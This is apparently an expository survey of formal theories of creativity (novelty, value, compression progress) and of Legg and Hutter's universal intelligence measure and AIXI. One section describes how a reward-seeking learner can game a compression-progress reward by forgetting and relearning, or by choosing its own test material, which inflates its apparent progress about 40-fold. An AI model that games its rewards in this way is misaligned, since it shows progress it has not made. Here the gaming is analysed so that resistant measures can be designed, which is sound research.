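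In *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, Ventura and Brown (2024) argue that searching directly for artefacts fails because good ones are too rare to find. Of the 17,576 possible strings of three letters, 1,340 are English words, so a random search soon finds one. But in Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book, they estimate that only about 1 in 10⁶⁵⁵'⁹⁸⁰ books consists entirely of English words, in any order. They conclude that a creator should search instead for short programs that produce good artefacts after a great deal of computation.

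Their figures are averages over all possible search strategies, most of which are hopeless. A creator needs only one good strategy, and the framework allows T to use any knowledge of R and E. Hiller and Isaacson's program produced longer melodies once it rejected single notes instead of whole melodies, although good melodies were still just as rare among the possible ones. The argument is therefore better evidence that T matters than that search is the wrong description. Ventura and Brown's alternative also has the original difficulty. They say it needs at least two kinds of evaluation, one for artefacts and one for the programs that look for them, and that a good way to evaluate the programs may be hard to find.

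At the 2026 ICCC, Luke and Cronin's *Transformation Is All You Need* proposed dropping R. They argue that the benzene ring was always valid for Kekulé, but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. They replace the rules with a topology for each creator, which sets how likely the creator is to arrive at each new artefact given the ones already found. Transformation means switching to a different topology, usually when the creator is stuck. One way to judge a topology, they suggest, is by the average or best value of the artefacts it has led to so far.

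By Luke and Cronin's measure, learning to move one middle note at a time looks like the transformation in the toy example, because it makes 42 new melodies reachable. Ritchie counts it as only a revision. The measure is practical because it uses results instead of a theory of good rules. But a new topology has no results until somebody tries it, so the creator still needs some reason to pick one untested topology over another.

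### Rules as a graph

Under Ritchie's definition, every rule change is equally transformational. Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, measure how much of a conceptual space depends on each rule. They represent the space as a network without loops, in which an arrow runs from each rule to every rule it presupposes. Rules that presuppose nothing are the axioms. A rule's transformative potential is the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

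In the toy example, "four notes chosen from seven" is an axiom, and the rule "begin and end on C" depends on it. A further rule, that the third note of such a melody must be higher than the second, would depend on both. The three constraints would then have potentials of 2, 1 and 0. Changing the scale could affect both of the other constraints, while changing the last rule would affect neither.

Schapiro and colleagues prove that the constraint with the greatest potential is always an axiom, provided that the space has at least one other rule. Any constraint that is not an axiom depends on a second constraint. Everything that depends on the first also depends on the second, and so does the first itself, so the second has at least one more dependant. If the second is not an axiom either, the same step applies again, and the chain must end at an axiom because the network is finite and has no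 loops.

The theorem follows almost directly from the method of counting, and it doesn't mean that every axiom matters, since some may have nothing that depends on them. But it captures something about scientific revolutions. In Newtonian physics, momentum is *mv*, mass times velocity. Einstein changed the assumptions about space and time beneath that rule, so physicists had to replace it with *mv* ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. Similarly, when geometers gave up the axiom that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it, they could no longer assume that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

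The graph shows how much a change would disturb, but it has no equivalent of E for evaluating whether the result would be any good, so Bundy's complaint that anyone can delete an axiom still applies. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that historical studies might yield criteria for good changes. They also say that the theory explains why a discovery was so transformative but not how the scientist made it, and that it may fit mathematics and other formal fields best.

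### Creative systems as decision-makers

Few AI systems state the rules R, T and E explicitly, but many fit a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, moves to a new state with some probability and receives a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Lahikainen and colleagues tried to translate this model into the framework, so that researchers could work out what kinds of creativity any such system is capable of.

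"Creativity and Markov Decision Processes" identifies eleven candidates for what should count as a concept in a Markov decision process, and works out three in detail. If a concept is a state, then the conceptual space is the set of all states. The agent cannot change that set, which rules out transformation in Boden's sense, or leave it, which rules out aberration. The paper suggests that using the agent's own model of the possible states as the conceptual space might solve this, because the agent can revise its model.

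If a concept is a single move from one state to another, the space contains the moves that are likely enough under the agent's policy. The space can be transformed, but only by changing the policy, which also changes the search. Wiggins deliberately separated the rules that define the space (R) from those that guide the search (T), but here the two cannot vary independently. The same is true if a concept is a whole sequence of moves. Whether a given system is capable of transformation therefore depends on how the framework is translated, a choice that Lahikainen and colleagues say they made partly by intuition.

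The last translation can give odd results for a language model. The model's state is the text so far and its action is the next token, so its conceptual space would contain every text that is sufficiently probable. Raising the temperature brings some texts into the space and pushes others out, which would amount to changing the rules of the style, though hardly anybody would describe it that way. Lahikainen and colleagues do require the agent to make the change itself and to gain valued new concepts from it, and normally a user sets the temperature. But a model that adjusted its own temperature and wrote one good new story as a result would seem to qualify.

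Learning raises a related problem, because a learner's idea of a style keeps changing. In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) say that transformation happens whenever new experience makes a learner change its hypothesis. A composer who has heard only melodies that end on C, and then hears C-D-C-D and widens the rule, has transformed the space. If the account starts after that change, the earlier learning counts as preparation, and the composer is only exploring a wide style. They conclude that one can distinguish exploration from transformation only by fixing a starting point.

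### How researchers use the framework

Wiggins meant his framework to describe creative programs, not to serve as a design for one. In *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, Ventura (2026) calls it too abstract to put directly into operation and observes that recent evaluations of generative AI have not used any of the field's theories of the creative process. Luke and Cronin found that only 37 of the 755 papers at the ICCC from 2010 to 2025 meaningfully discussed transformational creativity, and that the proportion at recent conferences was about half that at the early ones.

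Some researchers are still working on the foundations. The programme of ICCC's *Workshop on Theoretical Computer Science and Computational Creativity* (2026) included a talk by Jack Young and five colleagues, "A Minimal Model of Computational Creativity and the CSF". CSF stands for Wiggins's Creative Systems Framework. The organisers had also invited researchers to point out logical inconsistencies in the field's published formal work.

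## Can creativity be measured by novelty, value or compression?

The Creative Systems Framework represents value as a set of rules, E, but its users have to supply those rules. Other researchers have looked for a formula that scores an artefact directly. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early one, which the American mathematician George Birkhoff published in 1933. The formula is M = O/C, where M is an artefact's aesthetic measure, O is its order and C is its complexity. It favours orderly, simple artefacts. It doesn't account for what the viewer has seen before, so a pattern gets the same score on the first viewing as on the hundredth.

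### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians later defined the complexity of an object exactly, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is called *Kolmogorov complexity*, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use it in their definition of intelligence.

A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a program as short as "print 0 a thousand times" produces it. A list of a thousand coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program produces at most one list. So fewer than one list in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, since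 a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are both uninteresting. If creativity meant low complexity, the zeros would count as more creative, and if it meant high complexity, the coin tosses would. Intermediate complexity doesn't work either, because 500 coin tosses followed by 500 zeros have a complexity of roughly 500 bits and are just as dull. Complexity also doesn't depend on what came before, so a copy of a Bach chorale is exactly as complex as the original.

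Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice, because no program can calculate it for every object. If one could, somebody could use it to write a short program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that short program might be only a few thousand bits long, and since it prints the string, the string's complexity could not be more than a few thousand bits either.

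Compression software can only establish that a description of a certain length exists, and there may be a much shorter one. The decimal digits of π look random to any program that only checks which digits tend to follow which, yet a very short program generates all of them.

### Compression progress

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that simplicity alone isn't interesting. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes the length of a description depend on who is describing and when. His observer, a person or a program, stores what it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Something is beautiful to this observer if the observer can describe it briefly. It is interesting while the description is getting shorter:

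I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the thing observed, O(t) is the observer's state at time *t*, B is beauty and I is interest. For an observer that learns in steps, the reward for each step is simply the number of bits saved:

reward = length of description before learning − length after learning

Suppose a listener needs 800 bits to describe an unfamiliar fugue. She then notices that the second voice repeats the first at a different pitch, which shortens her description to 500 bits. Her reward is the 300 bits saved. On the next hearing the description shrinks only to 495 bits, so her reward is 5 and she is bored. By Schmidhuber's definitions, the fugue is now more beautiful to her than it was at first because her description is shorter, but it is barely interesting because the description has almost stopped shrinking.

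Rewarding an observer for finding shorter descriptions of what it sees deals with both the zeros and the coin tosses. An observer in a dark room soon has a very short description that can't get any shorter. An observer watching white noise has a very long one that can't get much shorter either. Both soon stop earning any reward.

In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded a program for its prediction errors, optimistically assuming that it would learn wherever it made mistakes. Such a program can get stuck on random noise, where its errors never stop, so in 1991 he began to reward improvement in its predictions instead.

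In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) turns the observer into a creator by adding a component that learns which actions bring the most reward. This component is separate from the part that learns to describe the world. In this theory, a scientist choosing an experiment and a painter choosing a colour are both looking for data that they will soon be able to describe more briefly.

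The theory explains a good deal about taste. A listener will choose a song whose pattern she can pick up quickly over one she has just heard ten times, or one so strange that she can find no pattern in it. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't, presumably because they can find the patterns in his music. The right balance of order and complexity depends on the listener, so there is no single ideal, as there might be for Birkhoff.

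Compression also gives a reason why some combinations work. Schmidhuber suggests that a good joke or artwork joins familiar things so that a description of the whole is shorter than the descriptions of its parts added together. Boden's example from *Macbeth* fits this well, since sleep and knitting can share the idea of mending.

But people can also save bits on things that have nothing to do with art. A commuter who discovers the pattern behind a bus timetable may shorten her description of it more than a reader shortens his description of a sonnet. By Schmidhuber's formula, the timetable is then more interesting than the sonnet, but it is hardly more creative. The formula measures how much an observer learns, and an observer can learn a lot from something made without imagination. Schmidhuber deliberately blurs the line between making and appreciating art, so he has no simple way to exclude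 the timetable.

Schmidhuber also leaves out some of the reasons people value art. A song may move someone because it was playing during a first kiss, and he says this is not the kind of beauty he has in mind. The formula also doesn't distinguish P-creativity from H-creativity. A child who rediscovers a theorem saves as many bits as the mathematician who found it first, if they started with the same knowledge.

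Schmidhuber's evidence was mostly anecdotal. He presented two of his own drawings, a face and a butterfly with a vase, built from simple geometric rules, and reported that some people found the face beautiful. He cited one experimental result, in which Baldi and Itti found that a related measure predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain rivals. That supports the theory as an account of where people look, but not of art. In 2008 he had only proposed asking people to predict sequences of events and report whether they enjoyed it most when they were improving fastest.

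### Can an observer cheat?

A program rewarded for learning may find ways to earn rewards without learning. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) works out when this can happen. Suppose the listener forgets the fugue, so that her description grows from 500 bits back to 800, and then learns it again. If she loses points for forgetting, her total is 300 − 300 + 300 = 300, which equals her improvement from start to finish. If only gains count, her total is 600, and she can earn another 300 each time she forgets and relearns the fugue.

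If increases in description length count as negative reward, the intermediate lengths cancel, so the total reward always equals the first length minus the last. Mittal and Gupta prove that the learner then can't raise its total without improving, provided that the scorer always uses the same test material and the learner can't choose it. A learner can still get a little reward from noise, but only once. If a screen of noise takes at least 1,000 bits to describe on average, a learner that starts with a 1,200-bit description can gain at most 200.

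One experiment compared rewarding prediction error with rewarding compression progress in programs that chose which of 32 families of grid puzzles to practise. Eight families were pure noise, so choosing evenly would waste a quarter of the practice. The program rewarded for prediction error spent 50 per cent of its practice on noise and reached a final accuracy of 33.8 per cent, while the one rewarded for compression progress spent 22 per cent on noise and reached 38.7 per cent. A program that practised every family evenly reached 37.6 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence against rewarding prediction error than for the practical benefits of rewarding compression progress.

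When a program earned rewards on material it had chosen itself, its apparent progress was about 40 times its real progress. Someone therefore has to choose a fixed set of test material in advance. This is easy for puzzles, but for music it means deciding which music is worth learning to hear.

### Unfamiliar but easy to learn

Ren proposes defining what is creative for a given observer by the reward used in the image experiments, which is how much an Appraiser model improves with practice. If L₀ is the Appraiser's error on first seeing an artefact and L_T is its error after T short rounds of practice, the basic score is L₀ − L_T. The Appraiser returns to its original state before each new artefact, so earlier artefacts don't affect the score.

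The limit on practice is an important difference from Kolmogorov complexity, which does not depend on how hard a short description is to find. The digits of π have a very short description, but no observer would discover it in ten rounds of practice, so the digits would score as badly as noise.

Ren tried the score on a network that had learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. Ren then gave it more digits, Greek and Korean letters, random static, and digits mixed with static. The basic score was too high for images full of static, because their errors started so high that even a poor learner could reduce them. Ren therefore multiplied it by two factors, one favouring images whose initial error is close to a chosen target and the other favouring images with a low error after practice. With this correction, the letters scored higher than noisy digits that had been equally unfamiliar at the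 start.

The simple definition was not enough by itself, so the researcher had to decide how strange an image should be. That target partly replaces a standard of taste.

Ren used 20 written prompts to generate colour images and compared them with 1,000 ordinary images for each prompt. At one setting, the new images that still matched their prompts were typically 4.6 times as far from the nearest ordinary image as ordinary images were from one another. But only 27 per cent of the new images matched, compared with 96 per cent of the ordinary ones. Existing methods that push images away from the usual ones had a similar trade-off.

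Ren ran all these tests, using other models to make the measurements and check whether the images matched. Ren acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people find the results creative.

### Shortening a conflict

A different use of compression avoids the bus timetable by asking what the shorter description is about. In *Creative Integration* (Nomura, 2026), solving a problem is creative if it resolves a real conflict between two ideas or demands and leaves less to describe than before. Someone who keeps two conflicting accounts, A and B, has to describe both of them, plus rules about when to use each one and a list of exceptions that neither covers:

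L_pre = L(A) + L(B) + L(boundary rules) + L(exceptions)

A new, unified account passes the test if C = L_pre ÷ L_post is greater than 1, where L_pre is the total length of the four parts and L_post is the length of the new account. If the parts take 100, 120, 30 and 50 bits, L_pre is 300 bits. A unified account of 200 bits gives C = 1.5, so it passes.

Since nobody can calculate the true lengths, Nomura counts principles, parameters, exceptions and boundary rules before and after. A case must also pass four checks:

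- Would the conflict remain if somebody supplied a missing ingredient?
- Do the two sides really compete, so that one can't simply do both?
- Does a new idea make the description shorter, rather than tidier wording or better settings?
- Does the saving come from the conflict itself, so that the boundary rules and exceptions disappear?

Nomura's main example is Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which replaced five or six separate laws for electricity and magnetism with four linked equations for a single field. It also predicted that light is an electromagnetic wave, which was not part of the original conflict. By contrast, a policy that sorts AI models into risk tiers may replace many scattered decisions with one document, but it fails the last check because the same dilemma comes back at the edge of each tier.

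Counting exceptions is less objective than it looks. Physicists explained a current differently depending on whether the magnet or the wire was moving, and Nomura lists this among the exceptions that Maxwell removed. But Einstein opened his 1905 paper on relativity by complaining that Maxwell's theory, as physicists then understood it, still had this problem. Nomura's appendix also credits relativity with removing the exception, so Nomura counts it twice.

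Nomura tested the criterion on 201 cases from 61 fields, including music, law and painting. Of these, 52 were labelled creative and 149 not creative, mostly by one curator. Language models then applied the rules without seeing the labels. They accepted 86.5 per cent of the creative cases and rejected 98.6 per cent of the others. So the rules reproduce the curator's judgements quite well, but a curator with different ideas about creativity could also write rules that reproduce their own judgements.

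Nomura set targets for four tests in advance, and the criterion missed one. When another agent described the same cases in different words, the answer to whether C was above 1 stayed the same 85 per cent of the time, below the target of 90 per cent. The rules did worse in a further trial where the models could choose how to frame each conflict, accepting all 29 creative cases but rejecting only 70 per cent of the rest.

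Under Nomura's rules, the same idea can count as creative or not depending on how it is described. If mathematicians introduced the square root of −1 so that *x*² + 1 = 0 would have a solution, the idea isn't creative, because they only supplied a missing ingredient. It is creative if the complex numbers are described as uniting algebra and geometry, which mathematicians had long kept apart. Nomura calls the criterion "decidable", which in mathematics means that a fixed procedure always gets the right answer, but here somebody first has to decide what the conflict was.

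Nomura also conjectures that all genuine creativity consists of resolving conflicts in this way, and that novelty and value are only symptoms of it. Nomura invites counterexamples, and Boden's street artist seems to be one. When the artist finds that her usual style can capture the hint of a smile, she has produced something new and good, but it is hard to say which two demands were in conflict. Nomura would probably call this routine exploration, which would protect the conjecture but exclude a kind of creativity that Boden thought important.

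### Multiplying newness, value and surprise

Another approach is to accept Boden's three criteria, measure each one and combine the results. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, multiply them:

C = N^α × V^β × S^γ

The formula multiplies newness (N), value (V) and surprise (S), each raised to an exponent that sets how much it matters in a particular field. If all the exponents are 1, an artefact with 0.9 for newness, 0.9 for surprise and 0 for value scores 0 overall. An earlier formula by Franceschelli and Musolesi added the three scores, which would give the same artefact 1.8. Multiplication fits the standard definition of creativity better, since random notes are new but not creative.

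Newness is the distance from an artefact to the nearest earlier one, so an exact copy scores 0. An artefact can be new without being surprising. A keyboard layout may be new and useful, but Yang and Tuzhilin say it isn't surprising, because everyone knows the letters can go in any order.

Yang and Tuzhilin first tried the formula on chess, using a database of 94,565 games. A move counted as new if nobody in the earlier games had played it. Its value came from the chess program Stockfish, and its surprise was its distance from the average of the moves that earlier players had made in the same position. For labels, they took 17,000 comments in which chess experts had used words such as "creative", ran them through three language models, and kept the moves on which all three agreed. That left 639 moves, 78 per cent of them labelled creative. They then fitted the formula's exponents to these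 labels.

On moves held back from the fitting, the formula scored 0.618, and a more flexible version scored 0.636. The score is roughly the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen creative move above a randomly chosen uncreative one, so guessing would give 0.5. Yang and Tuzhilin call the higher score satisfactory, partly because a medical prediction system had scored 0.60, but that system's task was unrelated, so the comparison is not helpful. The labels also favour the formula to some extent, because one of the questions put to the language models described creativity as novelty plus value plus surprise, which is the theory being tested.

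For paintings, value was the highest auction price, adjusted for inflation. Language models with a search engine wrote comments on the creativity of works by Käthe Kollwitz, Renoir and Picasso, and another program turned the comments into scores. This process labelled 1,862 paintings without direct human ratings. The formula's average error was about 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The small error may not mean much, because the language models had called most of the paintings creative. If the labels were nearly all alike, a formula that gave every painting the same score would also have a small error, and Yang and Tuzhilin do not report that comparison. They tried three ways of turning pictures into numbers, which should change both newness and surprise. The basic formula's average error was the same to four decimal places each time, which suggests that newness and surprise contributed very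 little.

Auction prices are a strange measure of creativity. The formula uses the highest price a painting has sold for so far, so the painting's score rises whenever it breaks its own record, even if it was in storage between sales.

### Creativity without value

In *Improbable Creativity* (2009), Alan Dorin and Kevin Korb of Monash University in Australia argue for leaving value out altogether. They say that whatever makes an activity creative must belong to the activity itself, while its value often comes later, from other people. Van Gogh and Copernicus were unpopular in their lifetimes. Critics and historians have long undervalued the work of women in art and science, and Dorin and Korb think it would be perverse to conclude that these women were less creative than men.

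Their definition is based on a *framework*, a procedure with some element of chance that produces artefacts. Cubism and a random number generator are both frameworks. Creativity means introducing and using a framework that is fairly likely to produce things that existing frameworks were unlikely to produce. Suppose painters following the old rules would show a face from the front and the side at once in one portrait out of a million, and Cubists in one out of ten. Cubism makes such portraits 100,000 times more likely, so introducing it was highly creative.

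Under this definition, an object is creative only through the framework that produced it. A factory that makes urinals isn't creative, but Marcel Duchamp was when he presented one as art in 1917. The definition also makes close imitation less creative, because the better EMI's mazurkas fit Chopin's style, the more likely Chopin's own framework would have been to produce them.

Dorin and Korb expected the objection that programs that rely on chance produce plenty of novelty but soon become dull. Racter, an early program that filled sentence templates with random words, amused its readers only briefly. Dorin and Korb reply that such programs have a very narrow range, which readers quickly exhaust. This also explains why most people tire of Strachey's love letters after reading ten.

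Dorin and Korb's definition counts worthless novelty as creative. Suppose a program writes only sonnets in which every fourth word is "turnip". Earlier poets were very unlikely to write one, so by this definition the program is extremely creative. Dorin and Korb can accept this because they want to be able to talk about creativity that nobody values, and they suggest the term "valued creativity" for the other kind. But if arbitrary rules are enough, anyone can be as creative as they like without effort, which was Bundy's complaint about deleting axioms.

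The Van Gogh example also shows only that people at the time failed to recognise the value of his paintings, not that the paintings had none. A definition can require value and still allow for late recognition, but it then needs an account of value that doesn't depend on what people think, and nobody has found a formula for that.

Dorin and Korb say that their definition includes Schmidhuber's as a special case. If a new pattern doesn't fit any of an observer's frameworks, the observer needs a new framework, which shows that the pattern was creative for that observer. But the two theories disagree about the turnip sonnets. Compression progress handles this case better, because Schmidhuber's observer would spot the trick within a few lines, collect a small reward and lose interest once there was nothing left to learn.

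### When is something new?

All these proposals rely on some idea of novelty. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* defines it using formal learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can work out from examples. In the paper's example, a record shop customer keeps naming songs that belong to "grey music", a genre the shop assistant doesn't know. After each song, the assistant may revise his guess about what the genre includes. A song is novel if he hasn't already heard it as an example, and transformative if it changes his guess.

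The theory includes a proof that neither property guarantees the other. A stubborn assistant may never change his mind, however many new songs he hears. Another may dismiss a strange song as a mistake the first time and change his guess only when the customer names it again, when it is no longer novel.

Novelty does become necessary if the assistant's guess depends only on which songs he has heard, not their order or how often he heard them. Hearing an old song again adds nothing to the set, so it can't change his guess. Many descriptions of creative programs make this assumption when they start from an inspiring set, Ritchie's term for the existing works that guided the making of a program. According to the theory, this may leave out something important about people, who can change their minds about a piece only on the second hearing.

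Their definition treats novelty as yes or no, so a Bach chorale with one wrong note would be as novel as the first piece of twelve-tone music.

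## How was general intelligence given a formula?

Psychologists had as much trouble defining intelligence as researchers have had defining creativity. The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that there seemed to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70. Lewis Terman, for instance, called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

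Many of the definitions treated intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with its surroundings, linked it to success at some goal, and stressed the ability to adapt to new goals and situations. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because an agent that lacked them would fail in many environments.

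### Agents, environments and rewards

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this sentence mathematically. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action.

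In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, "two" becomes the best guess. Nobody tells the player about the bias, so a good player has to keep count of the results and change strategy.

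The reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter took this idea from animal training, where a trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it treats. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what it must do to get the reward differs from one environment to the next, so the formula doesn't need a theory of which goals are worth pursuing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that practically any problem fits this scheme, from playing chess to writing an award-winning novel. For the novel, the environment would have to include whoever gives the award.

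Rewards also arrive at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer takes the lead after round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much the distant future matters. Legg and Hutter avoid having to decide this by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment that gives rewards forever must then give smaller and smaller ones, and how fast they shrink determines how much it matters to earn rewards early in that environment.

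### The formula

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

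There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1 to 4, but it gives 58 when *k* is 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

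A toy version with only three environments shows how the sum works:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Y | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Z | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.2 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.25, and Agent B scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.031 = 0.231. Agent A scores higher, although Agent B did better in two of the three environments, because X counts eight times as much as Z.

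The full formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does brilliantly in one fairly complex environment but fails nearly everywhere else. A simple learner that remembers which actions have paid off, and usually repeats them, scores higher. Legg and Hutter also imagine a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns much more. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. Looking two rewards ahead would lead it to climb, and this kind of planning raises its universal intelligence.

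### AIXI

Legg and Hutter based their measure on Hutter's earlier equations for an agent he called AIXI, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. After each observation, it reduces the weight of the environments that made that observation unlikely. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over all the environments using their new weights, and takes the first step of the best one. It repeats the calculation before its next action.

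Suppose there were only two possible environments, one of complexity 2 in which the left lever gives a reward, and one of complexity 3 in which the right lever does. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so AIXI pulls the left lever, which is twice as likely to give a reward. If it gives none, only the second environment remains possible, and AIXI pulls the right lever from then on.

AIXI also has no separate drive to explore. It tries something uncertain only when the information could lead to more reward later (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Schmidhuber's observer, by contrast, is rewarded for the learning itself.

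The agent with the highest average score doesn't necessarily earn the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will say yes again, but on the thirteenth yes the man shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence so far.

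### Can anyone calculate it?

Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

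Legg and Veness built an approximate test by generating short programs at random in a language with a few symbols, and using each program as an environment. Shorter programs turn up more often, so they automatically get more weight. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and reversed the rewards half the time so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the order they had expected, and a computable approximation to AIXI came first. But it learned slowly and did relatively worse in shorter runs. The experiment shows that an approximation of the formula can work in practice and agrees with experts' ranking of a few simple learning programs. It gives little evidence of how the formula would rank agents that experts disagree about.

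### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists represent by a *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine can add or remove only a limited number of bits. That difference hardly matters for very long strings, but it matters a great deal here because each bit doubles or halves a weight.

In the toy example, suppose another language describes X in 5 bits, Y in 3 and Z in 2. Agent A now scores 0.025 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.075, and Agent B scores 0.0125 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3625. The agents and their rewards are the same, but Agent B's intelligence score is now nearly five times Agent A's.

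Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of machine can skew the measure toward any one environment as far as anyone likes. He designs a machine that runs the chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. The machine accepts programs for other environments only if they begin with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores as one of the most intelligent agents possible.

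Hutter himself helped prove the most damaging results. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable machine, this environment has a very short program and so a very large weight. If AIXI gives it ten times as much weight as everything else combined, the expected reward for departing is at most 1/11 of the maximum. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is higher than that, and will never find out whether departing would really end its rewards.

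An AIXI built on such a machine can score close to the minimum when scored on a different machine. There is also a machine on which an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. Their results also undermine Legg and Hutter's earlier claim that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible wherever any general agent could. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of starting weights can prevent this.

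The defenders' main reply is that these machines are contrived and that a simple, natural one would give reasonable results. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007 but expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness found that small changes to their language changed the results little, and were somewhat reassured that it was the first language they had tried. But making small changes to one language is a weak test of whether the choice of language matters.

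Nobody has defined exactly what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Researchers could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but they would then have to choose the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that the formula is incomplete until somebody chooses a machine, but they don't show that every choice is bad.

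Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids program lengths by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earned more reward there, by any margin. In the toy example, Y and Z would vote for Agent B in either language. But simple majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Alexander prevents this with an ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that settles which sets of environments are large enough to win. Different ultrafilters can give different winners, so the method replaces one arbitrary choice with another, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the kind of ultrafilter he needs.

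### Do simple environments count too much?

An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of less than a billionth. Hibbard pointed out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. Lucky early moves in very simple environments may count for more than good decisions in hard ones. He also thought that Legg and Hutter had misapplied Occam's razor. Short programs are better as answers, but Legg and Hutter used programs as the tests, and longer programs make harder tests.

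The weights have to shrink eventually, because infinitely many of them must add up to a finite total. Hibbard therefore tried a version with a finite number of environments, where complex ones could count for as much as simple ones or more. He assumed that an environment never returns to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. He proved that every agent then gets the same score. For every environment that rewards an agent for its next move, another is identical up to that point but gives no reward, so experience doesn't help the agent predict what comes next. A useful measure has to favour environments where it does.

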